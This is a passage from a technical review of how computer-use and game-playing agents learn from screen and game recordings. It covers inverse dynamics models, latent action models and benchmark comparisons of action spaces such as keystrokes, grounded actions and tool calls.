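| D (right) | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| S (brake or move back) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Space | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Average (macro F1) | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Some mistakes reversed the player's direction. When a car was stuck against a barrier and the player was reversing to the right, the model labeled this as driving forward to the left. In Cyberpunk, the model sometimes labeled walking backwards as walking forwards. Pillai and colleagues think the models have trouble separating the player's movement from the camera's. Giving the model an estimate of how each part of the image moved between frames raised macro F1 in Trackmania from 0.75 to 0.79, though they ran each version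 only once.

Pillai and colleagues' best Trackmania inverse dynamics model (IDM) was only slightly better than a clone they had trained to play the game. The clone's F1 scores were about 0.9 for W and 0.8 for A and D. The researchers suggest that the IDM may partly have learned how people usually drive instead of how each key changes the picture. Baker and colleagues found that an IDM had a large advantage over a clone, but their best IDM had thousands of times more training data. An IDM that has barely learned how keys change the picture has to rely more on players' habits, which predict the keys well on a race track because nearly everyone turns left at a left-hand bend.

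*Pixels to Keys* also cites D2E's keyboard accuracy on two games that its IDM had not seen: 63% for Battlefield 6 and 28% for Ogu and the Secret Forest. The 28% matches D2E's original results. The 63% appears in the text of *D2E*, but its table gives 48% for the IDM without any data from Battlefield 6, and 62% for an IDM trained specifically on that game. The table also lists 63% as the general model's correlation for vertical mouse movement, so that number may have been copied into the text by mistake.

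D2E's scores look much lower than those in *Pixels to Keys* partly because Choi and colleagues used a stricter test. They divided the video into 50-millisecond intervals and ignored those in which neither the person nor the model pressed or released a key. A key press predicted one interval late counts as two mistakes, one for the missing press and one for the extra one. This is a sensible test of timing, but many of these mistakes would hardly affect a game.

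Rare and invisible inputs are also hard to infer from recordings of office software. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to find GUI actions in screen recordings, using 154 hours of video with matching input logs. On 23 hours of other recordings, its overall F1 was 0.78.

| Action | F1 | Share of real actions found |
|---|---|---|
| Scroll | 0.86 | 80% |
| Click | 0.82 | 76% |
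| Type text | 0.75 | 64% |
| Drag | 0.62 | 52% |
| Press a key | 0.14 | 8% |

The overall score is close to the score for clicks because clicks made up 70% of the actions. Scrolling moves most of the page, while a key press may change little on the screen. The model also received only four frames a second, so it could easily miss a brief change on the screen. A clone trained on the model's labels would get examples of scrolling at close to the normal rate but almost no examples of people pressing a key such as Escape.

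### Training clones on inferred actions

For FDM-1, Standard Intelligence trained an IDM on 40,000 hours of recordings with known inputs, then used it to label a collection of 11 million hours of screen video. FDM-1 trained on part of that collection. The IDM starts with every action hidden, fills in those it is most confident about, and uses them to predict the rest. An earlier version, trained with a more standard loss, made typos extremely often, possibly because it chose each key separately. If a letter could have been typed in either of two frames, that version could put it in both or in neither.

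Standard Intelligence compared models trained on the inferred labels with models trained on recorded inputs. The models trained on inferred labels did better at hitting targets, operating interface controls and a symbol-memory task. They also improved with training on typing and a verbal-memory task, but more slowly than the models trained on recorded inputs. Standard Intelligence attributes the slower improvement to errors in the inferred labels. This fits the other evidence, since a video usually shows where the pointer goes but may not show exactly which keys produced a piece of text.

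The two groups of models learned from different videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label quality. The collection of online video was much larger, and the models trained on recorded inputs soon ran out of new material. Standard Intelligence could separate the two effects by having the IDM label the videos that already have recorded inputs, then training one model on the inferred inputs and another on the recorded ones. It would have to keep those videos out of the IDM's training data.

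Choi and colleagues found a similar split when they used game recordings to prepare models for robotics. Adding 1,055 hours of pseudo-labeled play raised success in simulated navigation from 75.3% to 83.3%, but lowered it on a set of object-handling tasks from 96.6% to 92.2%. They suggest that handling objects depends more on precise human data. Small labeling errors matter less when a robot chooses a route than when it closes a gripper.

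For VideoAgentTrek, Lu and colleagues labeled 39,000 YouTube tutorials, which produced 1.52 million steps. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on these steps and then on human demonstrations with recorded actions. It completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, an improved version of OSWorld, compared with 9.3% for a model trained on the demonstrations alone. More video helped, since the score was 13.3% with half of the video data.

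The gain came from more than the inferred actions. The first stage of training also included some examples of matching instructions to places on the screen, and GPT-5 had written a reason for every step in the videos. For each step, GPT-5 received the action, the screens before and after it, and the narration from a minute before the action to a minute after. The reasons can therefore contain more about intent than the picture does, because a narrator may explain why a total needs replacing. But they can also mention things the person had not yet said or done, which a clone could not know at that point. Tutorial makers also usually know the steps in advance, so their videos probably contain little real deliberation.

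*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained its inverse dynamics model (IDM) without any human recordings. A program browsed live web pages and saved over 600,000 examples, each with a screen, an action and the next screen. The IDM learned to infer the action from the two screens, and the researchers used it to turn 53,125 tutorial videos into sequences of actions. In a test on 100 examples of each type of action, its accuracy ranged from 86% for typing to 97% for waiting. The test examples came from the same browsing program, so the IDM may be less accurate on people's videos.

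Its action space consists of clicking, releasing the button, scrolling, typing text, waiting and moving the pointer. It has no action for keyboard shortcuts, so Cmd+C has no label even if the IDM could detect it. When the figure appears in D14, the best available label is probably "type 4180". A clone that learns this can produce the right spreadsheet, but the label omits that the worker took the figure from the email. If the worker had pasted a chart, no typing action could have reproduced it.

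To test how much label quality matters, Song and colleagues also labeled the same videos with TongUI, a method that uses an existing computer-use model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, to identify each action. TongUI got 72.3% of the actions right on the test examples, compared with 91.7% for the IDM.

| Model and benchmark | No video training | TongUI's labels | IDM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-VL 7B on OSWorld-Verified | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
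| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld-Verified | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on WindowsAgentArena | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

A model that could already use a computer fairly well did worse after training on poorly labeled videos than with no video training. Both sets of labels came from the same videos, so this is better evidence about the effect of label quality than the FDM-1 comparison.

The researchers also gave labeled videos to larger models as examples to read during a task. OpenAI's o3 completed 21.8% of the 369 tasks in OSWorld-Verified without examples, and the same share with only the video frames. Adding the inferred actions raised this to 23.0%, a gain of only about four tasks, and also adding reasons written by another model raised it to 24.3%.

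These scores are all from 2025 and are far below those of the best agents of the time. In the *Watch and Learn* experiments, Jedi, which combines o3 with a smaller model that finds things on the screen, reached 52.8%. Computer-use agents have improved considerably since. The two projects report different starting scores for the same Qwen model, 4.5% and 1.9%, so only comparisons within each project are informative.

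### Learning actions without labels

Unlike an IDM, which needs some recordings with known inputs, latent action models start without any. They learn their own codes, called latent actions, for what changes between frames. The best-known examples are LAPO, which Schmidt and Jiang introduced in 2023, and Genie, a larger model from 2024. According to Pillai and colleagues, LAPO learned from 8 million frames of simple video games and Genie from 30,000 hours of video.

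The method trains two networks together. The first looks at a frame, o, and the next one, o′, and produces a short code, z. The second receives o and z and tries to predict o′:

z = f(o, o′),  ô′ = g(o, z)

Training reduces the squared difference between the real next frame and the predicted one, ‖o′ − ô′‖². *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains that both networks see the current frame but only the first sees the next one, so the code has to carry whatever is new. The code is too small to hold a whole frame. If only the character the player controls changes, the most useful code represents how that character moved, which usually corresponds to the player's action.

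The researchers then train a clone to predict these codes from the current frame. Finally, they use a few recordings with known inputs to learn which code corresponds to which real action.

A latent action describes a visible change, so different inputs with the same result can receive the same code. For example, pasting 4180 into cell D14 leaves the same screen as typing it there. If nothing on screen changes when the worker presses Cmd+C, that frame will look like a null action. An ordinary IDM could learn from its labeled examples that a paste usually follows a copy, but a latent action model that compares only neighboring frames cannot learn this.

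### When the background also moves

The method works less well when other things on the screen change. Suppose the worker has a video call open next to the spreadsheet. The call changes in every frame, so a code that describes the other person's face will reduce the prediction error more than one that describes the worker's pointer.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analyzed this mathematically for a simplified model in which each new frame is the old one plus two changes:

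o′ = o + q + ε

Here q is the change caused by the person's action and ε is every other change. If neither can be predicted from the current frame, training is equivalent to principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The code therefore captures the largest changes, regardless of their cause. Suppose the code can hold only one number, the pointer's movement has a variance of 1, and the video call has a variance of 4. The code will represent the call, because that leaves an error of 1, while representing the pointer would leave an error of 4.

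Zhang and colleagues also found that the code contains less information about actions that can be predicted from the current frame, because the second network can predict the result of such an action without the code. This is a problem for learning from skilled people, whose actions are often predictable. The researchers suggest collecting data from more random behavior, but online videos rarely show people clicking at random.

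In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues tested LAPO on simulated bodies learning to walk, run and hop, with moving background videos, camera shake and color changes added. With these distractions, LAPO did worse than a clone trained only on the few examples with known actions. *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning* (2025) reports that in similar tests, LAPO's performance fell by a factor of 2.7 with moving backgrounds and 4.4 with all three distractions.

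Nikulin and colleagues improved LAPO with several changes, including a much larger code and a training loss that didn't require redrawing every pixel. These changes doubled LAPO's performance, but it was still only slightly better than the simple clone. Using known actions while learning the codes, instead of only at the end, helped much more. With labels for 2.5% of the data, the final agent recovered 44% of the performance of a clone trained on every true action. It also predicted actions against new backgrounds better than an ordinary IDM trained on the same labels.

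That result did not extend to learning from different bodies. When Nikulin and colleagues learned the codes from three of the simulated bodies and tested them on the fourth, the agent did no better than a clone trained only on the few labeled examples. Videos of people using unfamiliar software could pose a similar problem.

Lee, Cho and colleagues showed in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) that a code can also contain part of the next frame. They used pairs of videos in which different robots made the same movements, and computed a code from a frame showing the first robot and a next frame showing the second. When the model used this code to predict what would follow the first frame, it produced something resembling the second robot. The code had carried the robot's appearance as well as its movement, which leaves less room for information about the action.

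According to their analysis, a small number of action labels helps because the labels push the model to give an action the same code regardless of what happens in the background. Image encoders that respond less to the background help for a similar reason. *Segment to Focus* looks for a solution that needs no action labels while the model learns the codes.

None of these distraction experiments used recordings of office work, where the person's own actions also differ greatly in how much they change the screen. Scrolling a spreadsheet can change most of its pixels, while correcting one digit in cell D14 changes a few dozen. A code trained to predict the whole screen would probably represent the scroll well and the correction badly, even though the worker opened the sheet to make the correction.

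## Comparisons of action spaces on the same tasks

Most of the clones so far used one action space each, and their tasks differed, so their scores cannot show which action space is best. A direct comparison would require training several clones that differ only in the form of the recorded actions. They would need to share at least the demonstrations, the base model (the pretrained model each clone starts from), the training budget, and whatever carries out the coarse actions.

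Two clones can have the same training budget in recordings or in number of examples. The office worker's ten seconds supply 303 examples to a clone of key states and three to a clone of GUI actions. If both clones train on the same recordings, the GUI clone gets about 1% as many examples. This comparison suits a team with a fixed stock of recordings. For a team with a fixed amount of computing power, it makes more sense to train both clones on the same number of examples, which means the GUI clone sees 101 times as much office work.

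Prediction accuracy can't fairly compare clones with different action spaces, because choosing among three decisions is easier than choosing among thousands of pixels. Researchers have to run the clones and count the tasks they complete instead. When a clone outputs a coarse action such as "correct the total", that count partly measures the program that carries out the action.

### Too little data, or the wrong format

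One early disagreement about action spaces turned out to be largely about the amount of data. MiniWob++ is a set of 104 small web tasks, such as filling in a form to book a flight. For its first version, researchers collected 17 hours of human demonstrations with keyboard and mouse, but clones trained on them solved only 5% more tasks than a random policy. Several later teams therefore let their agents act directly on the elements in a page's code, without moving a pointer.

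Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, returned to keyboard and mouse actions. They collected 2.4 million demonstrations from 77 people, about 6,300 hours, and trained an agent with both cloning and reinforcement learning. It matched people's average score, while either method alone did much worse. Performance was still improving at 400 times the data used in previous studies, so Humphreys and colleagues concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked demonstrations. A comparison on a small dataset can therefore make a fine-grained action space look worse than it is.

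They also preferred keyboard and mouse because people's recordings fit that format without conversion. In *From Pixels to UI Actions* (2023), researchers converted the same demonstrations into their own set of browser actions, but could support only 59 of the 104 tasks. Scrolling was hard to convert, and many demonstrations included copying and pasting, as the office worker's does. Comparing the formats on those 59 tasks alone would hide this weakness of the new one. Counting the other 45 as failures would reveal it, but would not distinguish actions a clone cannot express from those it failed to learn.

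### Five ways to label the same Minecraft play

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, compared action spaces on more than 800 Minecraft tasks. They used rules to relabel the keyboard and mouse recordings that Baker and colleagues had released with VPT in three coarser forms: motions, grounded actions (which name an object and its position in the picture) and skills. A learned encoder compressed stretches of input into a fourth form, latent actions. Unlike latent actions learned from video alone, these came from known inputs.

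All the clones started from Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with extra training on Minecraft questions and captions. One clone wrote out keystrokes and mouse movements as text. Each of the others chose a coarse action, A, and a smaller model, the controller, turned it into inputs, a:

A ~ π_high(A | o, instruction),  a ~ π_low(a | o, A)

World tasks involve moving around and handling things, such as finding and chopping down a certain kind of tree. Menu tasks involve crafting or smelting. Each clone attempted every task at least three times, in worlds that were not in the training data.

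| Action space | Example | World | Menu | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Approach(sheep, x=200, y=300) | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| Motion | "Go forward, turn left" | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| Latent | One of 15,000 learned codes | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| Skill | "Chop down trees" | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Keystrokes as text | Hold Ctrl and W, move the mouse by (4, −1) | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |

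Grounded actions did best on world and combat tasks, and keystrokes did far better in menus. The ranking also varied by task. The motion clone killed a sheep in nearly every attempt. The skill clone was the weakest on world tasks overall but chopped down trees in 95% of attempts.

Some of these differences follow from what each format can express. A motion command such as "turn left" cannot select a slot in a crafting menu, so the motion clone could not succeed at crafting. A grounded action needs a visible target, so when the sheep is behind the player, the grounded clone may only be able to output "explore", while the motion clone can turn round.

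Software computed the coarse labels from the recordings, so they add no information about what the players wanted. The rules presumably also used the picture or the game's own records, since key presses alone don't identify a sheep. Grounded actions can still be easier to learn, because the base model can already recognize a sheep and one label replaces many key presses whose exact timing hardly matters.

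### How far to trust the ranking

The keystroke clone trained on 3.59 billion tokens and the coarse clones on 1.58 billion each. The extra training cannot explain why the keystroke clone did worse than the grounded-action clone on world tasks, but it may have helped the keystroke clone in menus. Wang, Li and colleagues matched the coarse clones by number of action tokens, which may correspond to different amounts of play.

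The controllers are a bigger problem. Each coarse format had its own, which the team trained separately, following earlier projects. The skill clone's 11.3% could mean either that skills are hard to predict or that its controller carries them out poorly. ROCKET-1, an earlier agent that also directs a controller to marked objects, scored 27.9% on the same combat tasks, slightly more than the grounded clone, so much of the fighting ability may lie in the controller. Giving each controller the correct coarse actions and counting how often it succeeds would help separate the controller's failures from the clone's.

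Scores also varied a great deal between tasks, with a standard deviation of 38.5 points for grounded actions on world tasks and 35.2 for motions. These figures describe how unlike the tasks are, and the averages are more certain than they suggest. If the 800 tasks were split evenly, each group would have about 267, and the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be roughly

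√(38.5² + 35.2²) / √267 ≈ 3.2 points

The actual difference was 9.7 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance but may depend on which tasks the benchmark includes. Wang, Li and colleagues tested ten tasks from each group more intensively, with over ten runs each. On the ten combat tasks, grounded actions scored 28.2% and keystrokes 27.1%, a gap of about one point, compared with 16.5 points on the full set. The keystroke clone's advantage in menus remained, at 14.0% against 3.7%.

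Two models with the same kind of output can also differ a lot. JARVIS-VLA, an earlier model that outputs keyboard and mouse actions directly, scored 18.5% on combat and the keystroke clone scored 10.0%, a larger gap than most of those between formats.

### Writing the coarse action first

To remove the separate controllers, Wang, Li and colleagues trained models to write a coarse action and then the keystrokes that carry it out. They call this Chain of Action. The model learns the probability of the pair:

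P(A, a | o, instruction) = P(A | o, instruction) · P(a | o, instruction, A)

For "chop down a tree", the model might first write the position of an oak log and then, with that position in its context, write the key presses for walking there. Hu and Clune's Thought Cloning splits the problem the same way, but uses a thought instead of the coarse action.

The extra writing takes time. With grounded actions, the Chain of Action model ran at 1.22 frames a second, compared with 5.61 for the version with a controller. Minecraft normally runs at 20 steps a second, so neither is fast enough to choose a new action at every step.

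*OpenHA* contains two different sets of scores for the models trained on a single coarse format, so it is hard to tell how much Chain of Action helps. The grounded model reaches 30.1% on world tasks and 27.4% on combat in the first set, but 24.9% and 14.8% in the second. The second set is probably correct, because most of the figures in the first reappear elsewhere as the scores of a combined model trained on several formats. In the second set, writing the motion first raised combat success from 4.3% to 15.8%, but the grounded model did much worse than the grounded clone with its own controller.

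The combined model was trained on keystrokes, motions and grounded actions, and could produce output in any of three formats. The table compares it with models trained for one format each. The single-format motion and grounded models have no menu score.

| Format of the answer | Model | World | Menu | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes only | Single-format | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |
| | Combined | 27.5% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
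| Motion, then keystrokes | Single-format | 31.2% | – | 15.8% |
| | Combined | 24.8% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Grounded action, then keystrokes | Single-format | 24.9% | – | 14.8% |
| | Combined | 30.1% | 35.1% | 29.8% |

*OpenHA* reports three scores for the combined model in its main results, but they come from two formats. The model scored 30.1% with grounded answers, and 32.5% and 31.9% with keystrokes.

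The two keystroke rows are the fairest comparison in the study. Both models started from the same base and learned from the same collection of play, with 3.59 and 3.62 billion training tokens. Both produced only keystrokes when tested, and neither needed a controller. The combined model, which was also trained to predict coarse labels, did better in menus and much better in combat. On the ten intensively tested combat tasks, the gain was smaller but still large, from 27.1% to 40.0%. A coarse action space can apparently help a clone that never uses it after training. OpenCUA's written reasons worked similarly, since the model kept most of its success when it skipped them.

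### What a short-term goal adds to keystrokes

TaskFrame, from October 2026, keeps a separate controller but trains it together with the planner. The planner writes short instructions and ends each one with a special marker. The controller receives only the planner's internal activity at that marker, a list of numbers called an embedding, and not the words of the instruction.

Wang, Pu and colleagues varied the information the controller received about the player's short-term goal and measured how well the system predicted people's inputs in recordings not used in training.

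| What the controller receives | Keys (F1) | Mouse buttons (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| The planner's instruction, as text | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| The planner's embedding, after joint training | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| An annotator's instruction | 0.29 | 0.52 |

Knowing the short-term goal nearly doubled the score for keys. But even with the annotators' instructions, which described what the player actually did, the score was less than half the maximum. Wang, Pu and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from the controller. Some of it may be unavoidable, since two players doing the same task, such as killing a cow, will not press the same keys in the same frames.

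Embeddings had a small advantage over text, but the controller that received text had missed the final stage of joint training. That alone could account for the difference, so the result does not show that text loses anything important.

In live play, TaskFrame killed the target animal in 51% of attempts. The rate fell to 25% with an empty goal and 13% with the wrong goal, so the controller does follow the goal it receives. However, it cannot detect when a goal is complete, so an outside procedure has to switch it to the next one. The planner also does not revise its list after a failure. An office version would need a way to detect, for example, that data had been pasted into the wrong cell.

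### Tool calls depend on what the agent can see

The Minecraft benchmark in *LiveCraft* (Xie, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose models that receive instructions but no training on recordings of the game. It therefore measures how well existing models use an interface, which may differ from what a clone could learn from people with that interface. Its advantage is that it varies observations and actions separately.

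The agents acted either by holding keys and moving the mouse or by making tool calls for actions such as mining a block or crafting an item. They received either screenshots or a text description of the game's state. The table gives the average percentage of checkpoints passed in eight survival tasks, with the game paused while the models generated their responses.

| System | Screenshots, keyboard and mouse | Screenshots, tool calls | Text, keyboard and mouse | Text, tool calls |
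|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.0 | 29.8 | 42.2 | 70.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 21.4 | 24.4 | 45.1 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.4 | 32.6 | 38.6 | 81.0 |
| GPT-6-astra | 15.8 | 16.0 | 27.7 | 75.7 |

Switching to tool calls raised the average across the four systems from 38.4 to 68.1 with text, but only from 24.2 to 25.7 with screenshots. Three of the systems gained between 28 and 48 points with text. A tool call handles the movements, but an agent working from a screenshot still has to find the block it wants to mine and point to it, whereas a text description already identifies the block.

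Each system attempted each task only once per setting, so differences of a few points mean little. The combination of screenshots and tool calls was also at a disadvantage, because its screenshots showed a spectator's view without the game's usual display. GPT-6-astra often gave up. It ended all 16 of its runs with screenshots, keyboard and mouse on these tasks with time remaining, so its scores partly measure persistence.

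All the clones in *OpenHA* worked from pictures. The results in *LiveCraft* suggest that *OpenHA*'s ranking of action spaces might change if its clones also received a list of nearby objects.

### Pausing the game

When agents played in real time using screenshots, keyboard and mouse, 14 to 44 seconds of game time passed between actions. Pausing the game while they thought cut deaths from 10.5 to 5.7 per hour of game time. It raised three systems' scores by 4 to 9 points and lowered DeepSeek's by 7, but none of them completed a task. With text and tool calls, pausing helped far more, adding 10 to 47 points.

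Pausing the game therefore widens the average lead of text and tool calls over screenshots with keyboard and mouse from 20 points in real time to 44. A test that pauses while the model responds also hides how much delay would hurt slow methods such as Chain of Action.

The agents were still slow when they acted through tool calls. On six maps that require timed jumps, falls or fights, they averaged no more than 5 points out of 100 in any real-time setting. A person would handle these moves with keystrokes, and a clone that outputs key states many times a second has a chance of doing the same.

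Xie and colleagues also tried much coarser tools that automatically find routes, gather materials and fight the dragon. With these tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98.9 on the survival tasks in real time, up from 51.2 with the simpler ones. On 20 player-made maps with mazes, puzzles and obstacle courses, its score rose only from 28.4 to 39.6. The designers had built the tools for survival play, and many of the maps required other kinds of play. The tools also reported blocks hidden from view, so part of the gain came from information that a player at the keyboard would not have.

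### Mixing clicks with code

Many computer-use agents can now both click and write commands. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that can switch between shell commands and mouse or keyboard actions within a task. *OS-Wizard* (2026) also adds commands for particular programs, but only ones that a user could have entered through the program's own interface. This restriction makes comparisons fairer because these commands give the agent no extra access.

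*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) measured each part of such a mixture on OSWorld's desktop tasks. One model delegates work to a second that writes code and a third that clicks and types.

| Allowed actions | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| Clicks and typing only | 50.7% | 11.2 |
| Both | 60.8% | 10.2 |

Song, Dai and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to completing tasks in fewer steps, which gives errors fewer chances to compound. But adding code to clicks saved only one step on average, so it probably helped more by making some tasks possible or easier. The comparison also changes more than the action space, because different models write the code and operate the screen.

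*UltraCUA* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared action spaces using the same model. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate 26,800 successful runs by a system that was built around OpenAI's o3 and could click or call ready-made tools. The base model completed 23.4% of OSWorld tasks. The trained model completed 27.0% with its tools and 25.1% with them switched off, so nearly half of the gain remained without them. This is not quite a fair test of clicking, because the model had learned to rely on tools. A model trained on click-only runs of the same tasks would be a better comparison.

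The imitating model had also learned from o3 how to call tools without learning when they were worth calling. Yang and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for successful runs that used a tool. Despite the bonus, it used tools less often after this training, and failed runs with tool calls fell from 122 to 66.

With stronger models, the choice of channel matters less for success. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 three ways to work: code, screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and accessibility data, the structured description of buttons and fields that programs provide for tools such as screen readers. With all three, it scored 65.6% on OSWorld. Without screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it scored 66.1% but took 12% more steps. Without accessibility data, it scored 62.8%.

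Models with the same channels available also favored different ones. On the desktop, GPT-5.4 made 80% of its calls through accessibility data, while Claude Opus 5.5 made 94% through the screen. A ranking of action spaces based on one model may therefore not apply to another.

None of these mixed agents learned when to write code by watching people. Software could convert the worker's edit into a single call, `set_cell_values({"D14": 4180})`, using a tool like one in *UltraCUA*, and could relabel thousands of office recordings the same way, as rules did for the Minecraft play. BrowserBC's written skills are a related conversion. But the worker never considered a script, so the recording contains no decision between clicking and coding. A clone trained on the relabeled version would learn the choice made by whoever wrote the conversion rules.
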